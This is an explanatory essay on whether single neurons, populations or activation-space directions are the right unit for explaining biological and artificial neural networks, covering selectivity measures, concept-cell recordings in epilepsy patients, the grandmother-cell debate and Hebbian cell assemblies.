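# Single neurons or distributed codes: what is the right unit for explaining a neural network?

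## Selectivity, distributed codes and the question of the unit

A neural network is a large collection of simple elements, called neurons, that pass signals to one another. The term covers brains, where the neurons are cells, and artificial networks, where each neuron is a small calculation in a computer program. Researchers who record one neuron at a time sometimes find one they call selective, meaning that it responds almost only to one kind of thing, such as cats or pictures of one particular person.

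Selective neurons are attractive because a person can describe in a word or two what activates them. Neuroscientists have argued for more than half a century about whether such descriptions explain anything about the network, and people who study artificial networks have since taken up much the same argument. The main alternative is to explain a network by patterns of activity across many neurons, where no single neuron has to mean anything by itself.

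### Neurons, activation space and directions

An artificial neuron takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other values unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation, or activity. The nearest equivalent in a brain is a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical impulses it sends per second. Artificial neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Many image networks run the same small calculation at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Researchers usually count the whole map as one unit.

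Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a picture gives them activities of 3 and 4. We can use these numbers as coordinates, so the picture becomes the point (3, 4) on a plane with one axis per neuron. A layer of a thousand neurons needs a thousand axes, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. The space with one axis per neuron is the layer's activation space, and every input to the network corresponds to a point in it.

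A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. The point (3, 4) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where each neuron's activity is multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. For example, the weights (1, 0) give the first neuron's activity, 3. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "single direction" for either one unit or any linear combination of units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit even more broadly, as any single number that the network's input determines, including a feature that a second network has learned to extract from the first.

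Directions matter because they can separate things that no single neuron separates. For example, a layer of two neurons might have activities (3, 4) and (7, 1) for two pictures of cats, and (3, 1) for a picture of a dog. The first neuron has the same activity for the dog as for the first cat, and the second has the same activity for the dog as for the second cat. But the projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5 for both cats and 2.6 for the dog.

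### Measuring selectivity

To put a number on selectivity, Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience. They showed a network many test images, sorted by class (cats, dogs, lorries and so on), and took each unit's mean activity for every class. The index is then:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) ÷ (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

A unit with a mean activity of 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (9 − 1) ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.8. The score is 0 if the unit has the same mean activity for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class.

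The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, as Morcos and colleagues point out. To see how much this can matter, take ten equally common classes. Identifying the class takes about 3.32 bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A unit that fires only for cats has a selectivity of 1. One time in ten it fires, which identifies the class and provides the full 3.32 bits. The other nine times it stays silent, which rules out only cats and provides about 0.15 bits. On average, the unit carries about 0.47 bits about the class.

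If a unit fires with activity 1 for five of the ten classes and is silent for the rest, its highest class mean is 1 and the other nine classes average 4/9, so its index is about 0.38. Yet this unit halves the possible classes whether it fires or not, so it carries 1 bit of information about the class, more than twice as much as the "perfect" cat unit. This measure is called mutual information, and Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with it as a check on the index.

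Averaging can also hide a second class that the unit responds to just as strongly. A unit that responds at 9 to cats, at 9 to tigers and not at all to the remaining eight classes also scores 0.8, because its average response to the nine classes other than cats is again 1. Without tigers in the test set, the same unit would score 1. A selectivity score therefore depends on which classes are tested. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks that process tables of data, warns of the same effect in its own measure, which tends to give higher values when the list of concepts is short. That study scores a neuron's information about a concept separately from its selectivity for the concept, which seems safer.

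A high mean for one class does not guarantee that the unit's strongest responses go to that class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, and found a hidden unit that scored 0.94 on a class-mean index for one class, although only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to that class. This can easily happen when there are many classes. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for each of 1,000 images of its preferred class, 2 for one in every hundred of 999,000 other images, and 0 for the rest. The mean for the other images is only 0.02, so the index is about 0.96, but nearly 10,000 of them activate the unit more strongly than any image from its preferred class.

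### Localist, sparse and dense codes

Selectivity is a property of a single neuron, while a code is the way a group of neurons represents things. The basic contrast is between localist and distributed codes. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* repeats the standard definition of a distributed code, in which each thing is represented by a pattern over several neurons and each neuron takes part in the patterns for several things. In a localist code, one neuron represents one thing, and an observer can interpret it without looking at any other neuron. The hypothetical "grandmother cell", a neuron for one specific person, would belong to a localist code. The code would still be localist if it had several copies of that neuron, because each copy could be interpreted on its own.

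Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, illustrates localist and dense codes with two everyday examples. The letter keys of a computer keyboard form a localist code, with one key per letter. The binary code that computers use for the same letters is dense. About half its digits are "on" for a typical letter, and no single digit identifies the letter. Sparse codes lie in between, with a small share of the neurons active for any one thing.

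The codes differ in capacity. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent 10 things if exactly one is on at a time. If exactly three are on, there are (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 patterns, and if any pattern is allowed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a population the size of a brain's, allowing any pattern gives far more patterns than a lifetime of experience could use, so capacity alone does not favour the densest code. Földiák also compares the codes on other properties.

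| Code | Neurons on, out of ten | Things it can stand for | Things it can show at once | Does learning carry over to similar things? | Tolerance of lost neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localist | 1 | 10 | no limit | no | none |
| Sparse | 3 | 120 | several | yes | high |
| Dense | any number | 1,024 | one | yes | very high |

Dense codes do badly at showing several things at once. With a localist code, two things are as easy to tell apart as two keys held down on a keyboard. But in the three-out-of-ten code, suppose that neurons 1, 2 and 3 stand for a cat and neurons 4, 5 and 6 for a chair. When both are present, all six neurons are on, and they contain 20 different groups of three, 18 of which stand for things that are not there. Földiák calls these "ghost" items. They are less of a problem in a large population, where a code can use only a few of the possible patterns and keep their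 overlap small. The drawback of a localist code is that its patterns do not overlap at all, so what a network learns about one thing does not carry over to others. Földiák concludes that sparse codes keep most of the advantages of both extremes and that evidence from the cortex supports them, though how sparse the codes are remained open.

High selectivity in individual neurons does not guarantee that their joint code is sparse or that it carries much information. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, make the point with neurons whose activities are perfectly correlated. Ten neurons that fire for every cat and nothing else each have a selectivity of 1, but all ten are on when a cat appears, and together they carry the same 0.47 bits as one of them. Four units that each fire for five of the ten classes have a selectivity of only 0.38 each, but together they identify every class if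 their preferred classes overlap in the right way.

### Response, readout and use

Much of the disagreement over selective neurons comes from confusing what a neuron responds to, what an observer can read from it, and what the network uses it for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this confusion through neuroscience and the study of artificial networks, and argues that evidence about one of these does not settle the others.

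Researchers find out what a neuron responds to by presenting inputs and recording its activity. The selectivity index and verbal labels such as "cat neuron" both describe these responses. Even these descriptions are easy to get wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe a neuron that fires for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common procedure is to show people only the pictures that activate the neuron strongly and ask whether a proposed label fits. "Animal" then fits as well as "pet", because people never see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 ways of scoring such labels and found that only five could reliably detect labels that were too broad or too narrow.

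Reading information out of a network is called decoding. The usual tool is a linear classifier, which looks for a useful direction by taking a weighted sum of many neurons' activities and comparing it with a threshold. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why a classifier's success proves less than it seems to. A classifier can use activity in the retina to tell one particular photograph of a cat from one particular photograph of a dog, because the two images differ in light and shade, but this doesn't show that the retina recognises cats. The classifier must also work on new cats and dogs before its success shows anything about the categories. Its weights are also a poor guide to what individual neurons encode. If one neuron's activity is signal plus noise and another's is the same noise alone, the best readout subtracts the second from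 the first, so the second neuron gets a large weight although it carries no information about the signal by itself.

Even a good decoder shows only that information is present. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. They also cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require.

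To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. The simplest method is ablation, in which they fix a neuron's activity at zero or at its mean, so that it no longer varies with the input, and measure how much worse the network does. They can ablate a direction in the same way. For example, the point (7, 1) has a component of 5 along (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) moves it to (4, −3), where that component is 0 and both neurons' activities have changed. The choice between zero and the mean affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage in an image network, so they used zero. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, consider the mean more principled because zero may be a value the rest of the network never normally receives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language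 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define their main test with the mean and report zero as well. Probably no rule suits every network. For example, a ReLU unit with activity 9 for cats and 0 for nine other equally common classes has a mean of 0.9, a value it never takes, but is usually at zero.

Ablating a neuron may change nothing if other neurons do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that an experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the job does not matter. Ablation can also make a part seem more necessary than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song immediately, because it upset other circuits downstream, while birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. An ablation shows that a network in its current state depends on a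 part, but finding out what the part does takes further experiments.

### Neuron, population or direction

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, with results that may differ between behaviours.

One view is that the neuron is often a good unit. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends a moderate version of this view for the brain: biological constraints can shape single neurons' responses so closely to the algorithm a brain region runs that the responses reveal it, although single neurons are not the only way to find it. For language models, Arora and colleagues argue that researchers have dismissed neurons too early.

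The population view starts from the joint activity of many neurons. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes a brain's activity during a task as a point moving through a high-dimensional space, and treats the point's path as the thing to explain. On this account, a single neuron's selectivity gives a partial view of the path.

The third position is that the unit is a direction, which may or may not lie along a neuron's axis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that studying neurons one by one will reveal little about a network that stores its information off the axes, and under the superposition hypothesis a layer has more such directions than neurons. Directions are harder to search than neurons, however. Mueller and colleagues observe that a researcher can test every neuron in turn, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding the right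 ones usually means fitting weights that are not part of the network.

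## The case for single neurons in the brain: grandmother cells and concept cells

Neuroscientists proposed that individual neurons represent particular people and objects well before anyone had recorded a convincing example. Recordings from patients with epilepsy have since revealed cells that come close to fitting this description, and researchers now disagree mostly about what to conclude from them.

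### Gnostic neurons, grandmother cells and Barlow's doctrine

In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single neurons respond to whole faces, hands or places. He was extrapolating from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that neurons at successive early stages of the visual system respond to more specific patterns. Konorski called his proposed cells gnostic neurons and expected those for the same kind of thing to lie together in a "gnostic field". He also drew on cases of brain damage, as Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces in particular, as we would expect if an injury had destroyed a field for faces.

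The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons, rather than just one, that respond only to a mother, whether she is seen from behind, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he used to eat, but he has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then goes on to study grandmother cells.

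Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, gave single neurons a general theory in 1972. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, put forward five claims, which he called dogmas:

1. To understand nervous function we need to look at interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on "the organized pattern of these intercellular interactions".
2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can "with the minimum number of active neurons".
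3. Each sensory neuron has a "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire. Experience and development match these features to "redundant patterns of stimulation", meaning regularities in what the senses receive.
4. Whatever we perceive at a given moment corresponds to activity in "a small selection" of the many high-level neurons. Every such neuron stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those "symbolized by a word".
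5. When such a neuron fires at a high rate, this corresponds to "high certainty that the trigger feature is present".

Barlow's fourth dogma is close to a grandmother-cell theory, but it requires several active neurons for each perception. According to Gross, Barlow thought that a single cell could not represent every aspect of what a person sees. Barlow called his high-level neurons "cardinal" cells, after the church's many cardinals, in answer to William James's idea of one "pontifical" cell, or pope, to which consciousness is attached.

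Barlow also stated a stronger form of the first dogma, that describing a cell's activity, its influence on other cells and its response to their influence gives "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The vision scientist David Marr replied in an imagined conversation, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces in part. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do, but objected that the dogma leaves out the computational theory, an account of what the system computes and why.

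In the early 1970s Gross and colleagues reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that responded selectively to faces and hands. Konorski took them as confirmation of his theory. But even the most selective face cells usually responded to several faces, though more strongly to some than to others, so they were poor candidates for neurons that represent a single individual.

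### The "Jennifer Aniston" recordings

Better candidates came from recordings in people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in their brains for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the electrode tips can record individual neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories.

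In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units from eight patients over 21 sessions. Of these, 343 were single neurons. The other 650 were "multi-units", in which a wire picked up impulses from several neurons that the researchers could not tell apart.

In a morning screening, patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers then found three to eight views of whatever had produced a response, and showed each picture six times in a later session. They counted a response only if it exceeded the unit's resting activity by five standard deviations and contained at least two impulses. By this criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

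Quian Quiroga and colleagues then checked whether a unit responded to the person or only to one photograph. For each responsive unit, they measured how well its activity separated all the pictures of one person or thing from the rest, and compared the result with 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. In 51 units, the activity separated the pictures of one person or thing better than it separated any of the random groups. Of these units, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

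One unit in the hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A face and a string of letters share no obvious visual features, so the unit must have been responding to something more abstract. A third unit fired to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's activity matched what the patient thought the picture showed.

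Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. But only about 5% of all units in the 2005 data met the test for invariance, even though the researchers chose test pictures to which some unit had already responded. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person and that person's name.

### Do concept cells respond regardless of context?

A cell that stands for a friend should respond to that friend at dinner, at work and in a memory. In rats and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change, so it was unclear whether human concept cells would change theirs too.

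In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with short stories. They recorded 737 units in nine patients. In each session they picked two people or places, at least one of which had made some unit respond, and put each into two different stories. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. The patients learned the four stories and then retold them.

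While the patients were learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 also distinguished between the two stories. The researchers could follow 22 of the 33 during the retelling, and none of those 22 distinguished between the stories then. The remaining 704 units did not distinguish between the stories during learning. A decoder that used every recorded unit identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for both. Both stories used the same picture of the person, which might have made this result more likely, but the patients saw no such picture when they retold the stories.

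Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found more exceptions in a larger study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, which recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", and the patient then compared two pictures to answer it. The activity of 597 neurons depended on the picture and that of 200 on the question. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question.

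Of the 597 picture neurons, 73 (12%) also varied with the question. The figure was 21% for picture neurons in the hippocampus, against 3% in the story experiment. One neuron fired only for a hamburger, but fired more when the patient had to think about having last seen one in real life. The difference between the experiments may mean little, because even if the true figure in the story experiment were also 12%, a sample of 33 units would contain at most one context-dependent unit about 8% of the time. The experiments also varied different things, since a question changes what the patient does with a picture, while a story mainly changes the surroundings. Together they suggest that context affects a substantial minority of concept cells, but not most of them.

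Another dispute is whether some of these cells respond to concepts at all. Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and found some that responded to groups of similar-looking faces, regardless of who the people were or whether the patient knew them. The researchers could predict a neuron's responses to new faces from the visual features it responded to most strongly.

In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that many of the responses could be false positives, because the patients saw each picture only once and the threshold for a response was two standard deviations. They also think the responses came too late to be part of visual perception. As a counterexample, they cite a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T, including his written name, and for Dolph Lundgren. Visual similarity probably does not explain that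 cell's responses, but one cell cannot show that feature neurons do not exist. More than half of the responsive units in the 2005 recordings failed the test for invariance, so the brain may contain both concept cells and feature neurons.

### Does each cell respond to only one thing?

The term "grandmother cell" combines three claims: that a cell responds to only one thing, that one cell is enough to represent that thing, and that the brain uses the cell to recognise it. Each claim needs different evidence, and a recording tests the first most directly.

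An experiment can test only a tiny sample of what a person knows. Suppose a patient is familiar with 10,000 things and sees pictures of 100 of them, chosen at random. The table gives the chances for three kinds of cell.

| Familiar things the cell responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance that it responds to any of the 100 pictures | If it responds, chance that it responds to exactly one |
|---|---|---|
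| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 64% | 58% |

A cell that responds to 100 things will probably look like a grandmother cell if it responds at all. The experimenter is also 64 times as likely to find this cell as to find a true grandmother cell. The experiment therefore tends to pick up the less selective cells and make them look more selective than they are. It can't rule out that a few exclusive cells exist, because it would nearly always miss them.

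Researchers have tried to correct for this with statistical estimates. Plaut and McClelland (2010) report published estimates for the medial temporal lobe in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that a neuron there responds to between 0.2% and 1% of distinct stimuli, or 20 to 100 of our 10,000 things. In 2008 Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a familiar thing activates about two neurons in every thousand, or some two million of the region's roughly one billion neurons. They concluded that each neuron may respond to 50–150 different things.

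These estimates depend on which pictures the researchers showed. Patients mostly saw things they knew well, which probably activate more neurons than average, and researchers are most likely to miss the most selective cells. The true code could therefore be sparser, but it would have to be at least 20 times sparser for each neuron to respond to only one of the 10,000 things.

Researchers have also directly observed cells that respond to several things. Eight of the 51 invariant units in the 2005 study responded to two people, or to a person and an object. When the researchers recorded from the Aniston unit again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in *Friends*. Quian Quiroga and colleagues cited results like these as reasons not to claim that any neuron codes for only one thing.

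If we may choose the label after seeing a cell's responses, we can describe almost any cell as responding to one broader thing, such as the blonde actresses in *Friends*. Such labels also fail in some cases. One cell responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga explain the pair by an association that the patient had learned, which need not follow any category.

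### Does one thing need only one cell?

Gross points out that the original idea allowed for many copies of each cell, so losing one or two would not remove a person's concept of their grandmother. Hardly anyone has defended the stricter claim that the brain has only one cell for each person it represents.

The recordings make it extremely implausible that only one neuron responds to a given person. The 2005 study recorded about 47 units per session from a region of roughly a billion neurons. If only one neuron responded to Aniston, the chance of recording it in a given session would be about one in 20 million. The cells' discoverers make this argument in *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, a Scientific American article. The title is misleading, since they argue that finding one such cell strongly suggests that there are more.

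A weaker version of the claim has better support. An observer who watched only the Aniston unit could have distinguished every picture of her alone from all the others in the session. Quian Quiroga and colleagues call such a code explicit, because an observer can tell who is present from a very small number of neurons. This describes only what an observer can read out, and the rest of the brain may rely on many more cells.

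### Bowers's defence of localist coding

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, revived the case for localist codes in 2009. Many psychologists at the time used parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, networks that spread their knowledge of a word or a face across many units. Supporters often said these models resembled the brain more than localist models did. Bowers argued that recordings of highly selective neurons fit localist models better.

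The argument depends on distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. Bowers illustrated this with the interactive activation model, a model of reading that has one unit for each word. The input "blur" activates the unit for BLUR strongly and the unit for BLUE a little, because the words share letters. The BLUE unit responds to both words but, in Bowers's terms, codes only for BLUE. A neuron that responds to two actresses could likewise code for only one of them.

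Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers never defined "codes for". They suggested that he meant where a network stores its knowledge, which is in the connections between units. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is in the connections of a single unit, so the model loses the word if we remove that unit. This is a clear sense of "localist", but recordings of activity can't establish it, because a unit in a distributed network may be just as selective. We would need to remove the cells and test whether the knowledge is lost, as Lettvin's surgeon did.

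They also denied that PDP models require dense codes. In these models, learning determines how many units are active. When similar inputs call for similar outputs, the network tends to learn denser patterns, which help it generalise. Two words or two faces can look alike but mean different things, so learning them tends to produce sparser patterns that interfere less with each other. A PDP theorist would therefore expect selective neurons in the parts of the brain that process faces.

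Plaut and McClelland also object that localist theories have no way to define what counts as one thing. They imagine Bowers eating a piece of toast one morning. He has never seen that piece before, so he must recognise it from experience with other toast. A single unit for all toast cannot represent the difference between white and brown bread, or between butter and Marmite. Adding a unit for each variety doesn't solve the problem, because some further difference will always matter to somebody. And if every piece of toast ever seen has its own unit, a new piece must activate many of them at once, which is no longer a localist code. This seems a serious problem for categories. It is less serious for individual people, and Plaut and McClelland themselves count a specific grandmother among the least problematic cases.

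In a separate reply in 2010, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman distinguished two versions of the grandmother-cell hypothesis. In the first, each concept has only one neuron, which the recordings had already made untenable. In the second, many neurons each respond to the same single concept. No experiment could establish this version, because nobody can show a patient every concept. The recorded neurons often responded to more than one thing, and these were usually related.

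Bowers answered both comments the same year and maintained that PDP models are biologically implausible. One argument was that the 50–150 stimuli estimated for each neuron might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland show that this cannot be right, because by those estimates a neuron responds to at least 0.2% of distinct stimuli. If 0.2% amounted to one thing, the brain would have only 500 things to represent.

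A better argument is that the grandmother cell theory is only about how the brain codes familiar items. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers complains that critics attack a version of the theory that its supporters never held, since nobody claimed that there are neurons for faces a person has never seen. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells*, a later paper that Bowers co-wrote, argues that most of the evidence against the theory is irrelevant because it comes from studies with unfamiliar stimuli. This is a fair criticism of experiments that show monkeys the faces of strangers. It applies much less to the human recordings, where the researchers used famous people and pictures chosen after talking to the patient, and still found cells that responded to two of them.

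The distinction between responding and coding also implies a difference in timing. If an Aniston cell fires for Kudrow only because Kudrow reminds the patient of Aniston, it should respond later to Kudrow than to Aniston. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which patients learned to associate two unrelated things, and some neurons that had responded to one began to respond to the other. In about half of the cases, the new response came as quickly as the old one. This suggests that those neurons had joined the group of cells that codes for the second thing, so they coded for both.

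*The Value of Failure in Science* also criticises Bowers's argument, because compatibility with the data shows only that grandmother cells are possible, which is a weak standard for a scientific hypothesis.

### Holding several things in mind at once

Bowers argues for selective cells on different grounds, that they would help keep items in short-term memory distinct. People often hold several words or faces in memory at once, and overlapping patterns then make it ambiguous which items are present, as Földiák's "ghost" items illustrate. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

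The University of Bristol explains the idea with the names RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY. To see how bad the problem can get, we can add ROSS and give each name two of four neurons:

- RACHEL: neurons 1 and 2
- MONICA: neurons 3 and 4
- JOEY: neurons 1 and 3
- ROSS: neurons 2 and 4

Each name can be identified when it appears alone. But RACHEL and MONICA together activate each of the four neurons once, and so do JOEY and ROSS. No readout could distinguish the two pairs. Using one neuron per name would remove the ambiguity.

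In 2014 Bowers, Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis tested whether the need to represent several things at once would make a network learn selective units. They trained a recurrent PDP network, which can hold information over time because it feeds its activity back into itself. When it had to represent several words at once over the same units, it learned units for individual letters and words, and more of them as the number of words increased. Nobody had built these units in, so the result undermines the assumption that PDP networks always learn distributed codes. Bowers suggests that the cortex may learn highly selective codes for the same reason, to support short-term memory.

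The argument supports selectivity, but it doesn't require one neuron per thing. By one estimate, each familiar thing activates 0.2% of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about two million. If we assume for simplicity that unrelated things have unrelated patterns, a person thinking of ten things at once would have about 2% of the neurons active. We would then expect about 2% of the neurons for an eleventh thing to be active by coincidence, compared with all of them if the person were thinking of it too. The brain could easily tell these cases apart. Things that a person associates share more neurons, so Aniston and Kudrow would be easier to confuse, but a sparse code still avoids most of the ambiguity without giving each thing its own set of cells.

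### Does the brain use these cells to recognise things?

In Lettvin's story, the surgeon removed the cells that represented Portnoy's mother, and Portnoy could no longer recognise her. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* (2016) finds no real reports of anyone losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. The paper argues that this suggests grandmother cells, even if they exist, do not cause recognition.

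The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe typically respond to unrelated things, so the cells for one person are scattered among cells for other things. A stroke or an injury damages a whole patch of tissue and could not destroy only the two million cells for that person, so we would expect no such patients whether or not the cells matter.

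Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he did about as well as other people on perceptual tasks. The concept cells in this region are therefore unlikely to be what lets a person recognise a face or a dog in a picture. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that these cells serve memory instead, as building blocks for recalling events and linking the people and places involved. H.M.'s case is evidence against the simplest version of the grandmother-cell hypothesis for these cells, though cells elsewhere in the brain could do the recognising.

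Bausch and colleagues provide some evidence for a role in memory. The activity of their picture and question neurons varied with how well the patients did the task. After the experiment had paired pictures with questions, firing in picture neurons in one area also predicted firing in question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. These findings are correlations, however, and a neuron's activity can correlate with a task even if the brain could do the task equally well without that neuron.

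Stimulating a neuron is a more direct test. In an experiment published in 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to lick when they felt electrical stimulation in the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch. When the researchers stimulated a single neuron, the rats licked slightly more often than on trials without stimulation. A single cortical neuron can therefore affect behaviour. But the rats only had to notice that something had happened, so the experiment does not show whether one neuron's activity can make an animal or a person recognise anything in particular.

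An important next step in research on concept cells, according to the University of Bonn's (2026) announcement of the study by Bausch and colleagues, is to deliberately disrupt the interaction between picture and question neurons and see whether people can still retrieve the right memory.

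## The case for populations in the brain

Researchers who study concept cells record a neuron and try to find out what makes it fire. Other neuroscientists think this is the wrong place to start, because a neuron's contribution depends on what many others are doing at the same time. They try to explain the activity of the whole group instead.

### Hebb's cell assemblies

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb gave an early and influential version of this view in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He described theories of the cortex at the time as lying between two extremes. At one extreme, the cortex works like a telephone exchange, connecting particular sensory cells to particular motor cells. At the other, it is so uniform that only the overall distribution of excitation matters, not which cells are active. Hebb believed that neither could explain thought, because neither allowed for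 brain activity that continues for some time between a stimulus and a response.

Hebb proposed a learning rule in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. If the same sight or sound often activates the same neurons, their connections strengthen until the neurons can keep one another active briefly after the stimulus has gone. Hebb called such a group a cell assembly. In his theory, an assembly's activity represents whatever activated it, and thinking is a series of assemblies in which each helps to activate the next. Brown (2020) writes in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* that the cell assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution, although researchers cite the learning rule more often.

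Hebb studied patients in Montreal who had lost large amounts of brain tissue, sometimes with little effect on their memory or intelligence. As Klein explains in *The Hebb Legacy*, Hebb inferred that the neurons behind these abilities are widely distributed. In his theory, no single neuron is essential to any habit or perception. The same would be true of a brain with thousands of copies of each grandmother cell, so we can't tell which theory is right from the fact that people can lose a neuron without losing a habit or perception. The theories differ because a neuron can belong to several of Hebb's assemblies, in which case its activity alone doesn't identify what the brain is representing.

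The theory was speculative, and at first it left out inhibition, by which neurons suppress one another's activity. In 2019, 70 years later, Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues tested it directly by stimulating chosen neurons in the visual cortex of mice that had learned to respond to a visual pattern. Activating as few as two neurons could set off the rest of an assembly and make a mouse respond when no pattern was present. This is good evidence that assemblies affect behaviour, though it also shows that very few neurons can activate one.

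### Distributed representations

By the 1980s, psychologists could simulate networks on a computer. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave reasons why a network might use a distributed code.

One advantage of distributed codes is that learning about one thing carries over to similar things. In their example, a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose that units 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent a chimpanzee and units 1, 2, 3 and 5 a gorilla. To store the fact about chimpanzees, the network adds 0.25 to the connection from each active unit to a unit for liking onions. That unit then receives a total of 1 from the chimpanzee pattern and 0.75 from the gorilla pattern, although the network has learned nothing about gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orang-utans dislike onions,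 it weakens the connections from the three units that all apes share. The total from the gorilla pattern falls, and the knowledge about onions ends up mostly in the connection from unit 4, which only chimpanzees activate.

A localist network can generalise in this way only if its designer adds links that spread activity between the units for similar species. But many units would then be active for each species, and Hinton and colleagues admit that such a network is hard to classify as local or distributed.

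They also tested how well a distributed code survives damage. Their network had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning, and it learned to produce arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words. After long training, it was right 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. If each intermediate unit had stood for one word, the network would have lost the removed unit's word completely and made about 500 errors.

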